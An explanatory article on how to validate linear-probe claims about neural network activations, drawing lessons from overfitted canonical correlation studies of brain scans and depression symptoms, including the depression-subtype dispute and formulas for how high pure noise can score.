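# Validating probe claims on new data, with lessons from brain-behaviour correlation studies

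## What a probe measures and what a canonical correlation measures

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to a neural network's internal activity to test whether that activity carries information about a property of the input, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or a statement is true. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and partial least squares (PLS) are older statistical methods that brain researchers use to relate scans of many people to the same people's symptoms, habits and test results. All three methods start from data with many variables, search for a weighted sum of those variables, and return one number for how closely the sum matches something else.

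A high value for that number may reflect a stable fact about the network or the brain, or only the flexibility of a fit with hundreds or thousands of adjustable weights. Brain researchers encountered this problem on a large scale, and many of their published correlations shrank or vanished in new people. Probes rely on nearly the same mathematics, so the lessons from those studies apply to them too, though not in every respect.

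### Fitting a probe

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token position holds a vector called the activation, which is often several thousand numbers long. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines the activation as a running sum of the token's initial embedding and everything the layers so far have added. Because each layer and position has its own activation, a researcher has to pick a layer and a position before fitting anything. The last token is a common choice because, in a model that processes text from left to right, only the last position can draw on the whole text.

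Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used an experiment to choose which activations to probe. They ran a model on one prompt ending in a true statement and another ending in a false one, then copied individual activations from the first run into the second. Of the activations that shifted the model's answer towards "true", they chose those at the statement's last word and the full stop after it.

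For the rest of the recipe, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, are a good guide. They took 50,000 sentences from two text collections and damaged a copy of each by inserting random tokens, deleting tokens or shuffling five neighbouring ones. The originals got the label 1 and the damaged copies the label 0. They ran every sentence through a language model, saved the activation h at the last token, and fitted a logistic regression:

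p(y = 1 | h) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w holds one weight for each dimension of the activation, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The fit chooses w and b to make this quantity as small as possible:

−(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | hᵢ) + α‖w‖²

The first term is small when the probe gives high probability to the correct labels. The second penalises large weights (L2 regularisation), which limits how much the probe fits chance patterns in the sample. Wang and colleagues fitted a probe at each layer, used a held-out fifth of the data to choose the best layer and α, and then scored the chosen probe on benchmarks of human grammaticality judgments.

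Their main score was the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. One can compute it without drawing any curve: pair every positive example with every negative one, count the pairs in which the positive example gets the higher probe score, add half of the ties, and divide by the number of pairs. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Unlike accuracy, the AUROC needs no threshold, and a lopsided data set does not flatter it. (If nine examples in ten are positive, a classifier that always answers "positive" is 90% accurate and has an AUROC of 0.5.)

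The name "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted a separate linear classifier at each layer of image-recognition networks, without altering the networks, and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points at once. Belinkov (2022), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the idea to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties, and to several groups who soon did the same with sentence representations.

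### Canonical correlation and partial least squares

Suppose several hundred people have each had a brain scan and filled in a questionnaire. Table X has one row per person and one column per brain connection, and each entry measures how strongly the activity of two regions rises and falls together. Table Y has the same rows and one column per questionnaire answer. In *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024) used data of this kind on 948 people from the Human Connectome Project, a large American imaging study. They condensed each person's 64,620 connections to 100 summary variables before the analysis.

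Both methods choose a set of weights u for the brain variables and a set v for the answers, so that each person ends up with one brain score (an entry of Xu) and one behaviour score (an entry of Yv). They differ in what they maximise:

CCA: corr(Xu, Yv)

PLS: cov(Xu, Yv), with u and v held to length 1

PLS maximises covariance, which is correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. It therefore favours directions along which people differ a lot, whereas CCA divides that variation out. In simulations with a known true answer, Helmer and colleagues found that PLS weights were biased towards the direction of greatest variance in the data, especially in small samples. The weights could be similar across samples and still be wrong.

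Two easily confused sets of numbers describe the result. The weights are the fitted coefficients u and v, and the loadings are the correlations of each original variable with the fitted score. Suppose one brain variable equals the behaviour score plus scanner noise, while a second variable records only that noise. The best weighted sum subtracts the second from the first, so the second variable has a large weight even though its loading is zero.

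### Where the two methods meet

If the questionnaire has only one answer, the weight v becomes a single number, which can flip the sign of a correlation but not change its size, so CCA has only the brain weights left to adjust. It then finds the weighted sum of brain variables that correlates best with the answer, as multiple regression does. If the answer is a yes-or-no label, the same calculation gives linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for separating two groups. Dinga and colleagues (2019) mention both reductions in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, which re-examines a well-known claim that CCA had revealed subtypes of depression. *Canonical Correlation Forests* (2015) and *Multi-view Orthonormalized Partial Least Squares* (2020) note that the link to discriminant analysis also holds for more than two classes.

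The algebra is short. Write m₁ and m₀ for the average activation in the two classes, and S for the covariance of the activations within a class. Up to a scale factor, the weights are then

CCA with one binary label: w = S⁻¹(m₁ − m₀)

PLS with one binary label: w = m₁ − m₀

The first line is Fisher's discriminant. It follows from the regression because, as *Cross-validation in high-dimensional spaces* (2018) explains, regressing on labels coded as two numbers gives the discriminant's direction. The second line follows from the PLS algorithm in *Partial least squares discriminant analysis* (2018), which computes its first weights by multiplying the transposed data table by the labels. With centred data and one binary label, these weights point from one class average to the other.

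Both the difference of averages and Fisher's discriminant are used as probes. Marks and Tegmark recommend the plain difference of averages and note that their version with a covariance correction coincides with discriminant analysis. Sadeghi and Becker study the range between the two, using the formula w = (S + λI)⁻¹(m₁ − m₀), where I is the identity matrix. A large λ gives the difference of averages, and as λ shrinks the weights approach Fisher's discriminant. In brain research terms, their probes range from PLS to CCA. The small-λ end reaches CCA itself only if S has an inverse, and S has none when there are fewer examples than dimensions, as in their experiments.

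The distinction between weights and loadings also applies to probes. Multiplying a probe's weights by the covariance matrix of the activations gives what Sadeghi and Becker call the activation pattern, which equals the loadings except for a rescaling of each variable. For Fisher's discriminant, the pattern is the difference between the class averages, so the weights and pattern of the same probe can point in quite different directions.

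Logistic regression, the usual probe, is closely related to canonical correlation analysis (CCA) but is not an exact instance of it. If the activations in each class are normally distributed with the same covariance, logistic regression and Fisher's discriminant find the same direction given unlimited data. With fewer examples than dimensions, the two directions can differ. Sadeghi and Becker note that the logistic probe then approaches the direction that leaves the widest gap between the two classes as the penalty on the weights shrinks to zero. Researchers have nonetheless used both kinds of method together or compared their results. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applies PLS and a logistic probe to the same language-model activations. Alain and Bengio remarked that another group's CCA between a network's layer and the correct labels was very close to their own probes.

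Someone who fits a probe names the property first, whereas CCA also fits weights to the questionnaire answers, and nobody knows in advance what the resulting mixture will mean. This second set of weights gives CCA another way to fit noise. A probe's labels are fixed, but it can still fit noise because it often has thousands of weights on the model's activations.

### Three kinds of score

An in-sample score comes from the data used to fit the weights. A held-out score comes from data from the same source that played no part in fitting or in any choice, such as which layer to use. An out-of-distribution score comes from data collected or constructed in a different way.

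The in-sample score is the least informative of the three because a flexible enough model can fit noise as easily as real patterns. Alain and Bengio warned early on that a probe with too many features might fit even random labels, which would make its measurements meaningless. In-sample scores can exceed held-out scores even with plenty of data. In *Multivariate brain-behaviour associations in psychiatric disorders*, Vieira, Bolton and colleagues (2024) ran a CCA on 842 people with only 16 variables in total, far more people per variable than in most studies. The average correlation was 0.28 in-sample and 0.21 on people left out of the fit.

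Held-out scores are also imperfect estimates. In simulations by Helmer and colleagues, cross-validation (fitting on part of the data, scoring on the rest, and rotating the parts) underestimated the true correlation by about as much as in-sample scores overestimated it, because weights fitted to a small sample are inaccurate and do poorly on new people. An underestimate is the better error for someone guarding against an overclaim.

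Held-out data still share the peculiarities of the sample they came from. Vieira and colleagues acknowledge that both parts of the sample in their own demonstration went through the same recruitment and assessments, and that an independent sample would have been a harder test. Wang and colleagues ran a harder test of this kind by applying a probe fitted to damaged English sentences to other languages, without refitting it. On the largest Gemma model they tried, the AUROC was 0.83 for Swedish and 0.65 for Russian. Neither figure is close to perfect, but both are higher than the 0.66 and 0.47 obtained from the model's own probability for each sentence, the obvious alternative measure.

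Held-out testing has been a standard part of probing for years, but it was not customary in CCA studies. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt (2019) describes a probing experiment as a test of whether a representation has features that predict the property, can be extracted by a specified family of functions trained in a specified way, generalise to held-out examples, and do so better than a baseline. By contrast, Vieira and colleagues judged 68% of the 39 psychiatric CCA studies they reviewed to be at high risk of bias because the associations were tested only in-sample. When a probing study overclaims, the mistake is therefore less likely to be treating an in-sample fit as a finding and more likely to be inferring too much from a valid held-out score.

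### Four claims that a probe score may support

Researchers report a good probe score and then write that the network "represents" the property. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort the word's senses across neuroscience, philosophy and computer science into three: a state may merely carry information, it may carry useful information in a format that later stages could use, or it may affect what the system does. For probes, it helps to separate four claims.

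The most modest claim about a probe is that a linear function can recover the property from the activations. A held-out score above a sensible baseline is enough to support it. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, call this weak decodability. It is enough for some purposes, such as an alarm that only has to work on familiar data.

A second claim is that the network computed the property, rather than just passing on an input from which a probe could have recovered it anyway. Hewitt compares this to training a classifier on a camera's photographs, which wouldn't show that the camera had learned to recognise objects. Alain and Bengio argue from information theory that no layer can contain more information about the label than the layer before it, so when probes improve with depth, it is because the format of the information has changed.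 In ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, probe error fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. Training accounts for some of that drop, but it is unclear how much, because layers with random, untrained weights can also lower probe error. In a small network for handwritten digits, such layers cut the test error from 8% to 2%. Testing this claim therefore requires a comparison with probes on the raw input and on an untrained copy of the network.

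The third claim is that the probe tracks this property and not a confounder, which is something correlated with the property in the fitting data. Held-out examples from the same source can't distinguish the two, because they are correlated there too. In an unusually clear example, Bhardwaj and colleagues studied a robot-control model that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. They fitted a probe to predict how much of the task remained, and it explained 95% of the variance (R² = 0.95). Then they changed the instruction, for example from putting a pear on a plate to putting an apple on it, but kept the images the same. The robot in the images was now making no progress on the instructed task, yet the probe's output hardly changed. The probe had apparently depended on the images alone.

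When they refitted the probe at a deeper layer and included swapped instructions in the data, its output did respond to the swaps, but R² on ordinary data fell to 0.33. Part of that drop comes from the deeper layer and from the rough label they had to use, which counted every swapped instruction as zero progress. Even so, a reader comparing only the two R² values would have picked the wrong probe for any purpose involving the instruction.

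The final claim is that the network uses the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes a definition of representation proposed by the philosopher Harding, which requires that the activations bear information about the property and that the system use that information to perform its task. A probe alone cannot establish the second requirement, because its designer fits it after the network is trained and the network runs the same way without it. Activations can also hold what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls "leftover" information, which earlier stages produced and later stages never access.

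To test whether a network uses the information a probe decodes, one has to change the activations and watch the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) did this in image networks that count objects. Probes recovered the count well from the final-layer positions over the objects, but overwriting those positions did not change the answer. Overwriting the same positions in the middle layers did change it, although probes recovered little of the count there.

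Bhardwaj and colleagues also tried an intervention, pushing the robot model's activations along the probe's weights so that the probe would register more progress. The push left no trace in later layers, and the movements did not become more like those from later in the task. The researchers conclude that the signal does not steer the model. The model may still use progress in some way, because the probe's weights may be the wrong direction to push in. Sadeghi and Becker compared probing and steering for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the difference of averages than those that worked best for probing.

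Brain researchers can rarely run such a test. CCA treats its two tables symmetrically, as Vieira and colleagues note, so researchers cannot tell from a strong correlation whether brain connections shape behaviour or the reverse. They also cannot overwrite a volunteer's connections to find out.

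## How strong brain-behaviour correlations disappeared in new people

Brain researchers who cannot intervene have to rely on correlations as evidence, and CCA on a small sample usually produces a high one. In the best-documented example, a team reported in 2016 that it had used CCA to find four biological subtypes of depression. A Dutch team then applied the same procedure to other patients, obtained equally high correlations, and showed that chance alone would produce them. After several years of argument, members of the original team found a weaker correlation that holds in held-out patients, but the four subtypes remain in doubt.

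### Four subtypes of depression

A diagnosis of depression requires at least five of nine symptoms, so two people with the same diagnosis may share few of them. Drysdale, Grosenick and colleagues (2016), in *Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression*, looked for subtypes in brain scans rather than in the symptom list. They used resting-state functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen while a person lies in the scanner without doing a task. They correlated the signals of each pair of 258 brain regions, which gave about 33,000 connection strengths per person.

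They ran the search on 220 patients from two sites. All were in a depressive episode and had already tried at least two antidepressants without success. Clinicians had rated every patient on the 17 items of the Hamilton scale, a common measure of depressive symptoms.

Ordinary CCA does not work with 33,000 variables and 220 people, so the team kept only the 178 connections that correlated most strongly with individual symptoms before running it. The first two pairs of brain and symptom scores had correlations of about 0.95 and 0.97 (squared correlations of 0.91 and 0.95). One pair linked loss of pleasure (anhedonia) and slowed movement to connections between the frontal cortex and the striatum, a region involved in reward. The other linked anxiety and insomnia to mostly limbic connections, which are involved in emotion.

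The researchers then plotted each patient by the two brain scores and applied hierarchical clustering, which merges neighbouring points into larger and larger groups. They chose four groups, the smallest with a fifth of the patients and the largest with a third.

Response to treatment also seemed to depend on subtype. The team followed 124 patients through five weeks of transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head sends magnetic pulses into the brain. In subtype 1, 33 of 40 patients improved by more than a quarter on the Hamilton scale, compared with 4 of 16 in subtype 2 and 8 of 27 in subtype 4. The team asked for caution and for replication in new data, but also wrote that their results "define novel subtypes of depression that transcend current diagnostic boundaries".

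### The same procedure on 187 other patients

In *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, Dinga and colleagues repeated the original analysis as closely as they could on 187 patients from two Dutch studies, asking the original team about steps missing from the first paper. They kept 150 of 37,675 connections, matching the original ratio of selected connections to patients. They also picked the 17 items on a self-rated questionnaire that best matched the Hamilton scale. The first two canonical correlations (the correlations between the paired scores) were 0.99 and 0.97.

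Next they ran a ten-fold cross-validation. In each fold, they held out a tenth of the patients for testing and repeated both the selection and the CCA on the rest. The average correlation in the test sets was 0.07 for the first pair and −0.07 for the second. Each test set held only 18 or 19 patients, so the individual correlations are imprecise, but averages this close to zero are about what one would expect if the weights did not generalise to new patients.

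A conventional significance test gave no hint of trouble. It relies on Wilks' lambda, which combines all the canonical correlations into one number:

Λ = (1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²) … (1 − r₁₇²)

Λ gets closer to zero as the correlations get stronger. A formula gives the values of Λ to expect if the two tables are unrelated, and the Dutch result had p < 0.0001 by that formula.

The formula takes account of the 150 connections and 17 symptoms that went into the CCA. It takes no account of the 37,525 connections that the researchers had looked at and discarded. Between 37,675 connections and 17 symptoms there are about 640,000 possible correlations, and in pure noise some 640 of them would be strong enough to count as a one-in-a-thousand coincidence. The selection step collects just such coincidences and hands them to the CCA, which then combines them. (The formula is also an approximation for large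 samples, and 187 patients for 167 variables is not a large sample.)

Dinga and colleagues replaced the formula with a permutation test. They shuffled the rows of the symptom table, so that each patient's scan was paired with another patient's answers, and repeated the whole procedure, including the selection of 150 connections, 1,999 times. Any correlation in the shuffled data is due to chance. The first canonical correlation was at least as high as in the real data in about 64% of the shuffles (p = 0.64), and the second in 99%. Wilks' lambda had been overwhelming evidence under the formula, but it provided none once the test included the selection (p = 0.99).

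Brain connections and symptoms could still be related despite the p-value of 0.64. Mihalik, Adams and Huys (2020), in *Canonical correlation analysis for identifying biotypes of depression*, a commentary on the dispute, point out that half of the shuffled correlations were above roughly 0.99. A real association could hardly have stood out among correlations that high. The near-zero cross-validation result does not rule out a link either. In simulations by Helmer and colleagues, weights fitted to too few people did badly on new people even where a true correlation existed. The Dutch results therefore show that the procedure could not detect a link in a sample of this size, and that its high correlations were no evidence of one.

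### What one missing patient changed

Researchers name a CCA dimension by its loadings, so they call it "anxiety-related" when the anxiety items have high loadings. Dinga and colleagues checked whether such labels would still apply if the data changed slightly. They reran the selection and the CCA 187 times, leaving out one patient each time, and the individual loadings changed greatly.

With nearly as many variables as people, many quite different weightings fit almost equally well, and one person's data can determine which fits best. That person can also affect which connections are selected. The check was lenient, since a new sample differs from the old one by far more than one patient. Given the result, the Dutch team saw no point in comparing their loadings with the published ones.

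The clusters had a separate problem, because hierarchical clustering always produces groups, even from a single shapeless cloud of points. Drysdale and colleagues chose how many groups to keep partly by using the Calinski-Harabasz index, which compares the spread between groups with the spread within them. But some number of groups always has the highest index, even when the data contain no real groups.

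In the Dutch data, three clusters scored best. To test whether that score was evidence of real clusters, Dinga and colleagues drew 187 random points from a single Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the patients' brain scores, clustered them, recorded the best index, and repeated this many times. Indices as high as the real one were common (p = 0.45), and a second index, the silhouette, gave p = 0.19. The original study did not include a test of this kind. Its stability check measured whether patients stayed in the same cluster under resampling, but the resampling began only after the selection and the CCA, so it left out the two least stable steps. When the Dutch team reran the whole analysis with one patient left out, the clusters were not stable.

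They also doubted that subtypes would be useful to doctors even if the underlying dimensions were real. A small change in a patient's brain score might move them from one subtype to another, and their predicted chance of responding to treatment might fall from 80% to 20%. A prediction based on the continuous score would change gradually instead.

### What the original team had tested on new people

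The original study did test its subtypes on new data. It assigned 92 more patients from the same cohort to subtypes using only their scans, and each subtype's symptom profile resembled the one in the first 220 patients. Dinga and colleagues grant that this could not have happened without some real relationship between brain connections and symptoms.

Drysdale and colleagues also rescanned 50 patients after four to six weeks, and 90% fell into the same subtype. Their classifiers for distinguishing patients from healthy people were right for 86% of 477 people whose data had not been used in training. The classifiers assigned one of the depression subtypes to 69% of 39 people with generalised anxiety disorder, which often accompanies depression, but to only 10% of 41 people with schizophrenia, which is less closely related to depression.

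But none of these tests measured the canonical correlation in new patients, although the team could have done so by applying the CCA weights to the 92. A subtype can also predict something useful without being real. If you sort a crowd by height and divide it at three arbitrary points, the four groups will differ in shoe size. Similarly, Mihalik and colleagues note that if frontal connectivity is related to the response to magnetic stimulation, even unstable clusters may differ in how well their members respond. They add that the treatment test was not fully independent of the data used to form the clusters.

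This part of the case may be the most instructive for probing. Drysdale and colleagues used held-out data several times, and much of what they tested on it held up. But their claim to have found "subtypes" depended on two other claims, about the strength of the correlation and the existence of separate clusters, which they had not tested in the same way. A probing study can make a similar mistake if it reports held-out accuracy and then draws a conclusion that the accuracy is not evidence for.

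The original effect would also have been hard to detect in the Dutch sample. A quarter of the patients had an anxiety disorder without depression. By the depression questionnaire alone, 30% were not depressed at the time of the scan, and another 34% were only mildly depressed. The scans came from four sites with different average severity, and patients rated their own symptoms rather than being rated by clinicians. Dinga and colleagues accept that when an inexact replication fails, one can't tell whether the original finding was false or was true but doesn't carry over. They base their argument instead on the procedure, which can produce a correlation of 0.99 and a p-value below 0.0001 when there is no relationship at all, regardless of how ill the patients are.

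### The original authors' reply

The original team responded to an early version of the Dutch paper by adding the missing test of whether the correlation held in patients left out of the fit. In *Functional and Optogenetic Approaches to Discovering Stable Subtype-Specific Circuit Mechanisms in Depression*, Grosenick, Shi and colleagues (2018) fitted the CCA on a random 90% of the same 220 patients and measured the correlation in the other 10%. They repeated this 1,000 times for each number of selected connections, from 10 to 200.

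With 20 connections, ordinary CCA reached a median held-out correlation of 0.56. As the researchers included more connections, the in-sample correlation rose above 0.9, while the held-out correlation fell to about 0.1 at 190 connections. The 2016 analysis used 178, so its correlations of 0.95 and more would have nearly disappeared in held-out patients from its own sample. A simple hold-out test would have shown this before publication.

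The researchers then penalized large weights by replacing the covariance matrix of the connections, S, with S + λI. They did the same for the symptoms, with a second λ. The same change turns Fisher's discriminant into the range of probes that Sadeghi and Becker studied. The best median held-out correlation rose to 0.74, with 160 connections. Mihalik and colleagues report that in the published version of the paper, it rose from around 0 to 0.85, with about 176 connections.

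These figures are probably somewhat too high. The team tried 1,280 combinations of settings (eight values for each of two penalties and 20 different numbers of connections) and picked the one that scored best on the same held-out patients used for the reported figure. Grosenick and colleagues say that a claim about prediction in new people would need a further, untouched test set, and that they did not use one because their data were limited. All the test patients also came from the two original sites.

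To see whether the milder Dutch sample could explain the failed replication, they assembled 184 of their own patients with depression, anxiety or both, who had been scanned on four machines, and processed the scans the way the Dutch study had. They looked only at correlations between single brain connections and single symptoms. Ten of the 16 symptoms had more strong correlations than chance would produce, compared with 14 of 16 in the original sample, and the effects were smaller. A mixed sample does seem to make the relationship harder to find.

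But the team ran no CCA on these 184 patients, as Mihalik and colleagues note, so the comparison leaves open whether a better method would have succeeded where the Dutch analysis failed. Mihalik and colleagues suspect that the missing penalty contributed more to that failure than the milder illness did, and they mention an earlier study that used a penalty and found a depression-related dimension in people who were only mildly unwell.

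Dinga and two co-authors objected in a 2020 letter that the new analysis did not show whether the original dimensions or clusters could be reproduced. Grosenick and Liston (the senior author of the 2016 paper) replied that they were working on it.

### A penalised CCA on 328 patients

*Dimensional and Categorical Solutions to Parsing Depression Heterogeneity* (Dunlop, Grosenick and colleagues, 2024) reported the larger analysis four years later, from a group that again included Grosenick and Liston. The group used data from 328 patients, all scanned on one machine in Toronto, which removed differences between machines as a source of error. They added five scores from other questionnaires to the Hamilton items, to cover symptoms such as irritability and pessimism that the Hamilton scale omits.

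They also fixed the weakness in the 2018 test. They set aside a third of the patients, split the rest again to choose the penalties and the number of connections, refitted the model with those choices, and only then tested it on the patients they had set aside. Over 100 repetitions, the first canonical correlation averaged 0.91 in training and 0.49 in the held-out third. Even with a penalty and a larger sample, the training correlation was almost as high as in 2016 and nearly double the held-out one. A correlation of 0.49 means 24% shared variance, whereas the original paper had reported 91% and 95%.

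A correlation of 0.49 between brain scans and symptoms is still substantial. In 1,000 further splits, three dimensions had correlations from 0.23 to 0.47 in the test patients, all beyond what shuffled data produced. A fourth had a correlation of only 0.08, which was not distinguishable from shuffled data (p = 0.21). The drop from 0.74 in 2018 may be partly due to the cleaner choice of settings, but the patients, the symptom scores and the share of data used for training also differed.

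The content of the dimensions also changed. Anxiety and insomnia had shared a dimension in 2016, but now anxiety was grouped with low mood and insomnia had its own dimension. The researchers again formed four clusters from the first two dimensions, and the clustering was stronger than in shuffled data (p = 0.004). When they used all three dimensions, they found no significant clustering. They compared their clusters with those from a CCA on shuffled symptoms, whereas the Dutch test used points from a single continuous cloud. They acknowledge that the patients did not form markedly discrete groups.

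Patients in the two subtypes with less anhedonia responded better to magnetic stimulation, but the difference was only narrowly significant (p = 0.031, compared with about 0.00001 in 2016). Dunlop and colleagues state that their study is not a replication, because it includes some of the original patients. No independent team has yet shown that the four subtypes exist. A later group that included Andre Marquand, who co-wrote the Dutch study, concluded that researchers will find treatment-relevant subtypes only if they deal with variation in both symptoms and brains, according to a notice from the science news service AlphaGalileo (2025).

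### How common in-sample testing was

Drysdale and colleagues did more testing on new people than most of their field. Vieira and colleagues reviewed 39 psychiatric studies that used CCA or PLS and found that 68% had tested their associations only in-sample. The review counted held-out testing as adequate whether it used a reserved part of the original sample or an independent sample, and it reported that "very few" studies used an independent sample.

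Of the same studies, 80% had fewer than the ten people per variable that textbooks recommend as a minimum, and the reported associations tended to be strongest where this ratio was lowest. Noise would produce this pattern, because an analysis with fewer people per variable can fit chance variation in the data more closely.

Four of the studies in the review that mixed several diagnoses related symptoms or behaviour to functional connectivity, the type of data that Drysdale and colleagues had used. Three of the four found no significant association. Vieira and colleagues remark that these three were among the most robust studies in the review because they tested rigorously out of sample. This evidence is not wholly separate, since one of the three is the Dutch replication and Marquand also co-wrote the review. The reviewers also rated bias by their own judgment, because no established checklist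 exists for such studies.

### Results that held in part

Some high correlations shrank in new people without disappearing. Smith and colleagues (2015) reported a "positive-negative mode", a single axis that linked brain connectivity to many lifestyle and behavioural measures, with desirable traits towards one end and undesirable ones towards the other. The blogger Neuroskeptic gives the figures in *Scarred Brains or Shiny Statistics*. The canonical correlation was 0.87. In shuffled data, 5% of the correlations were 0.84 or higher, so the result was significant by a small margin. Smith and colleagues also fitted the canonical correlation analysis (CCA) on 80% of their participants and tested it on the other 20%, where the correlation was 0.25.

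The permutation test indicates that some relationship exists, and the held-out test gives an idea of how strong it is in people whose data were not used to fit the model. The drop in correlation from 0.87 to 0.25 reduces the shared variance from 76% to 6%. A reader who took the significant p-value as support for the figure of 0.87 would have greatly overestimated the strength of the relationship.

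Neuroskeptic suspects the same of a 2019 study by Yu and colleagues, which related 55 connectivity measures to four clinical scores in 189 patients with depression. It reported a "dramatic" association between connectivity and childhood trauma, with a correlation of 0.68. But shuffled data gave a correlation of 0.55 on average, and one above 0.62 one time in 20. Yu and colleagues had far fewer variables than Drysdale and colleagues, but most of the apparent effect was still due to chance. Without a held-out test, it is hard to say how much of the correlation would have remained in new patients.

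A much larger study shows that a result can pass a held-out test and still do poorly elsewhere. In *Multivariate brain-based dimensions of child psychiatric problems*, Xu, Dall'Aglio and colleagues (2023) studied 8,605 children from two cohorts, the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study in the United States and the Generation R Study in the Netherlands. In the American data, they used a sparse form of CCA, which sets many weights to zero, and found three dimensions linking brain connectivity to attention problems, to aggression and rule-breaking, and to withdrawn behaviour.

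All three dimensions generalised consistently to held-out ABCD children, but only to a limited extent to the Dutch children. The kind of overfitting that made the depression correlations fail in new people is an unlikely explanation, because it should have affected the held-out ABCD children too. The dimensions may have depended on something particular to the ABCD study that the fitted and held-out children shared, such as its scanners, its questionnaires or the kind of families who took part.

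## Sample size against number of dimensions

The Dutch team's CCA had 167 variables and 187 patients. Tables of that size will give a correlation near 1 even if they contain only random numbers. A few formulas use only the number of examples and the number of variables to predict how high a fit will score on pure noise, so a researcher can calculate this before collecting any data.

### How high a score noise can reach

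Suppose a regression predicts one symptom from p brain variables in n people, and the symptom has nothing to do with the brain. The regression will still explain some of the variance in its own data. The expected share is

E[R²] = p/(n − 1)

Once their average is subtracted, the n symptom scores can be treated as an arrow in a space of n − 1 dimensions. The p brain variables span a flat subspace of p dimensions, and the regression finds the point in it closest to the tip of the arrow. If the arrow points in a random direction, each dimension holds an equal share of its squared length on average, so the subspace holds p of the n − 1 shares. With 150 variables and 187 people, the regression would therefore explain 81% of the variance on average, which is a correlation of about 0.90.

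CCA gets further because it also chooses weights for the symptoms. Let q be the number of symptoms, and write a = p/n and b = q/n. If the two tables are unrelated and a + b is below 1, the largest squared canonical correlation in a large sample is close to

r² = (√(a(1 − b)) + √(b(1 − a)))²

*Canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional Gaussian vectors* (Bao, Hu and colleagues, 2017) gives the formula in this form and credits the underlying result to Wachter (1980). The formula isn't needed when p + q exceeds n − 1, because the two subspaces must then overlap and CCA finds a perfect correlation.

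For the Dutch data, a is 150/187 = 0.802 and b is 17/187 = 0.091. The two square roots are 0.854 and 0.134, so the first canonical correlation expected from noise is their sum, 0.988. The Dutch team found 0.99.

*Multivariate analysis and Jacobi ensembles* (Johnstone, 2008) derives an approximation for how individual samples scatter around this value. For pure-noise data sets with the Dutch study's dimensions, it gives a median of 0.985, with one in twenty above 0.991. The approximation doesn't account for the selection of 150 connections from 37,675, which probably explains why the median in the Dutch team's shuffled data was slightly higher, at roughly 0.99. For the original 2016 study, with 220 patients, 178 connections and 17 symptoms, the formula gives 0.985. The study reported 0.95 and 0.97, so both figures could arise without a real relationship.

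The formula holds whatever the correlations among the variables within a table, because CCA can undo those by changing the weights. Yang (2020), in *Sample canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional random vectors*, proved the same limiting behaviour for data that do not follow a bell curve, as long as extreme values are rare enough. Johnstone's approximation is reasonable with as few as five variables in a table. A review, *Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2024), includes a simulation with 500 samples and tables of 100 and 150 random variables, for which the formula gives a top correlation of 0.86. The review warns that in such data, correlations well above zero do not imply that the tables are related.

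### When a real correlation disappears in the noise

The same mathematics explains why the Dutch result could not rule out a real link. Suppose that one true correlation ρ connects the two tables. Bao and colleagues proved that it affects the largest sample correlation only if it passes a threshold:

ρ² > √(ab / ((1 − a)(1 − b)))

Below the threshold, the largest sample correlation settles at the same value as in pure noise. Above it, the squared sample correlation approaches

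r² = ρ²(1 − a + a/ρ²)(1 − b + b/ρ²)

which is always larger than ρ². For the Dutch data, the threshold is a correlation of 0.80. Brain connections and symptoms could have had a true correlation of 0.7, which would be an extraordinary finding, and the first canonical correlation would still have looked like noise.

Bao and colleagues checked the theory on 1,000 simulated data sets, each with 5,000 samples and two tables of 500 and 1,000 variables. At these sizes, noise alone gives a squared correlation of 0.50. They built in true squared correlations of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.16. The formula predicts sample values of about 0.66, 0.60, 0.54 and 0.50 respectively, and the simulations agreed. The weakest correlation was just below the threshold and couldn't be distinguished from noise.

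A permutation test does not solve this problem, because the relationship does not affect the statistic being tested. Lowering the threshold requires more people or fewer variables.

### Perfect probes for random labels

For classifiers, the corresponding result is Cover's theorem, published in 1965. It counts the ways of labelling N points that a flat boundary can separate without a single error. A probe on a 4,096-dimensional activation has 4,096 weights and a constant, or 4,097 adjustable numbers. Assume that the points are in general position, which here means that no 4,097 of them lie on one flat boundary. The number of separable labellings is then

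2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, 4096)]

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. Dividing by the 2ᴺ possible labellings gives a simple rule: the share that a probe can separate equals the chance of at most 4,096 heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin.

With up to 4,097 points there are at most 4,096 tosses, so the chance is 1 and the probe can fit every labelling perfectly. With 8,194 points it can fit exactly half of them. The share drops sharply around that number, from about 98% at 8,000 points to about one in 2,000 at 8,500.

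Alain and Bengio's early warning that a probe might fit random labels can therefore be quantified. If a probe on this activation perfectly separates the 4,000 true and false statements it was trained on, the result is no evidence about the network, because a probe would have fit labels assigned by coin flips just as well.

Once the sample is too large for perfect separation, in-sample scores on noise fall slowly as the sample grows relative to the number of dimensions. The table shows the in-sample scores to expect from pure noise. The probe columns assume a least-squares probe and equal numbers of positive and negative labels, assigned at random. The last column assumes a CCA on two datasets with the same number of variables, and the variable count includes both.

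| Examples per variable | Regression R² | Probe accuracy | Probe AUROC | First canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 84% | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 69% | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 63% | 0.68 | 0.44 |
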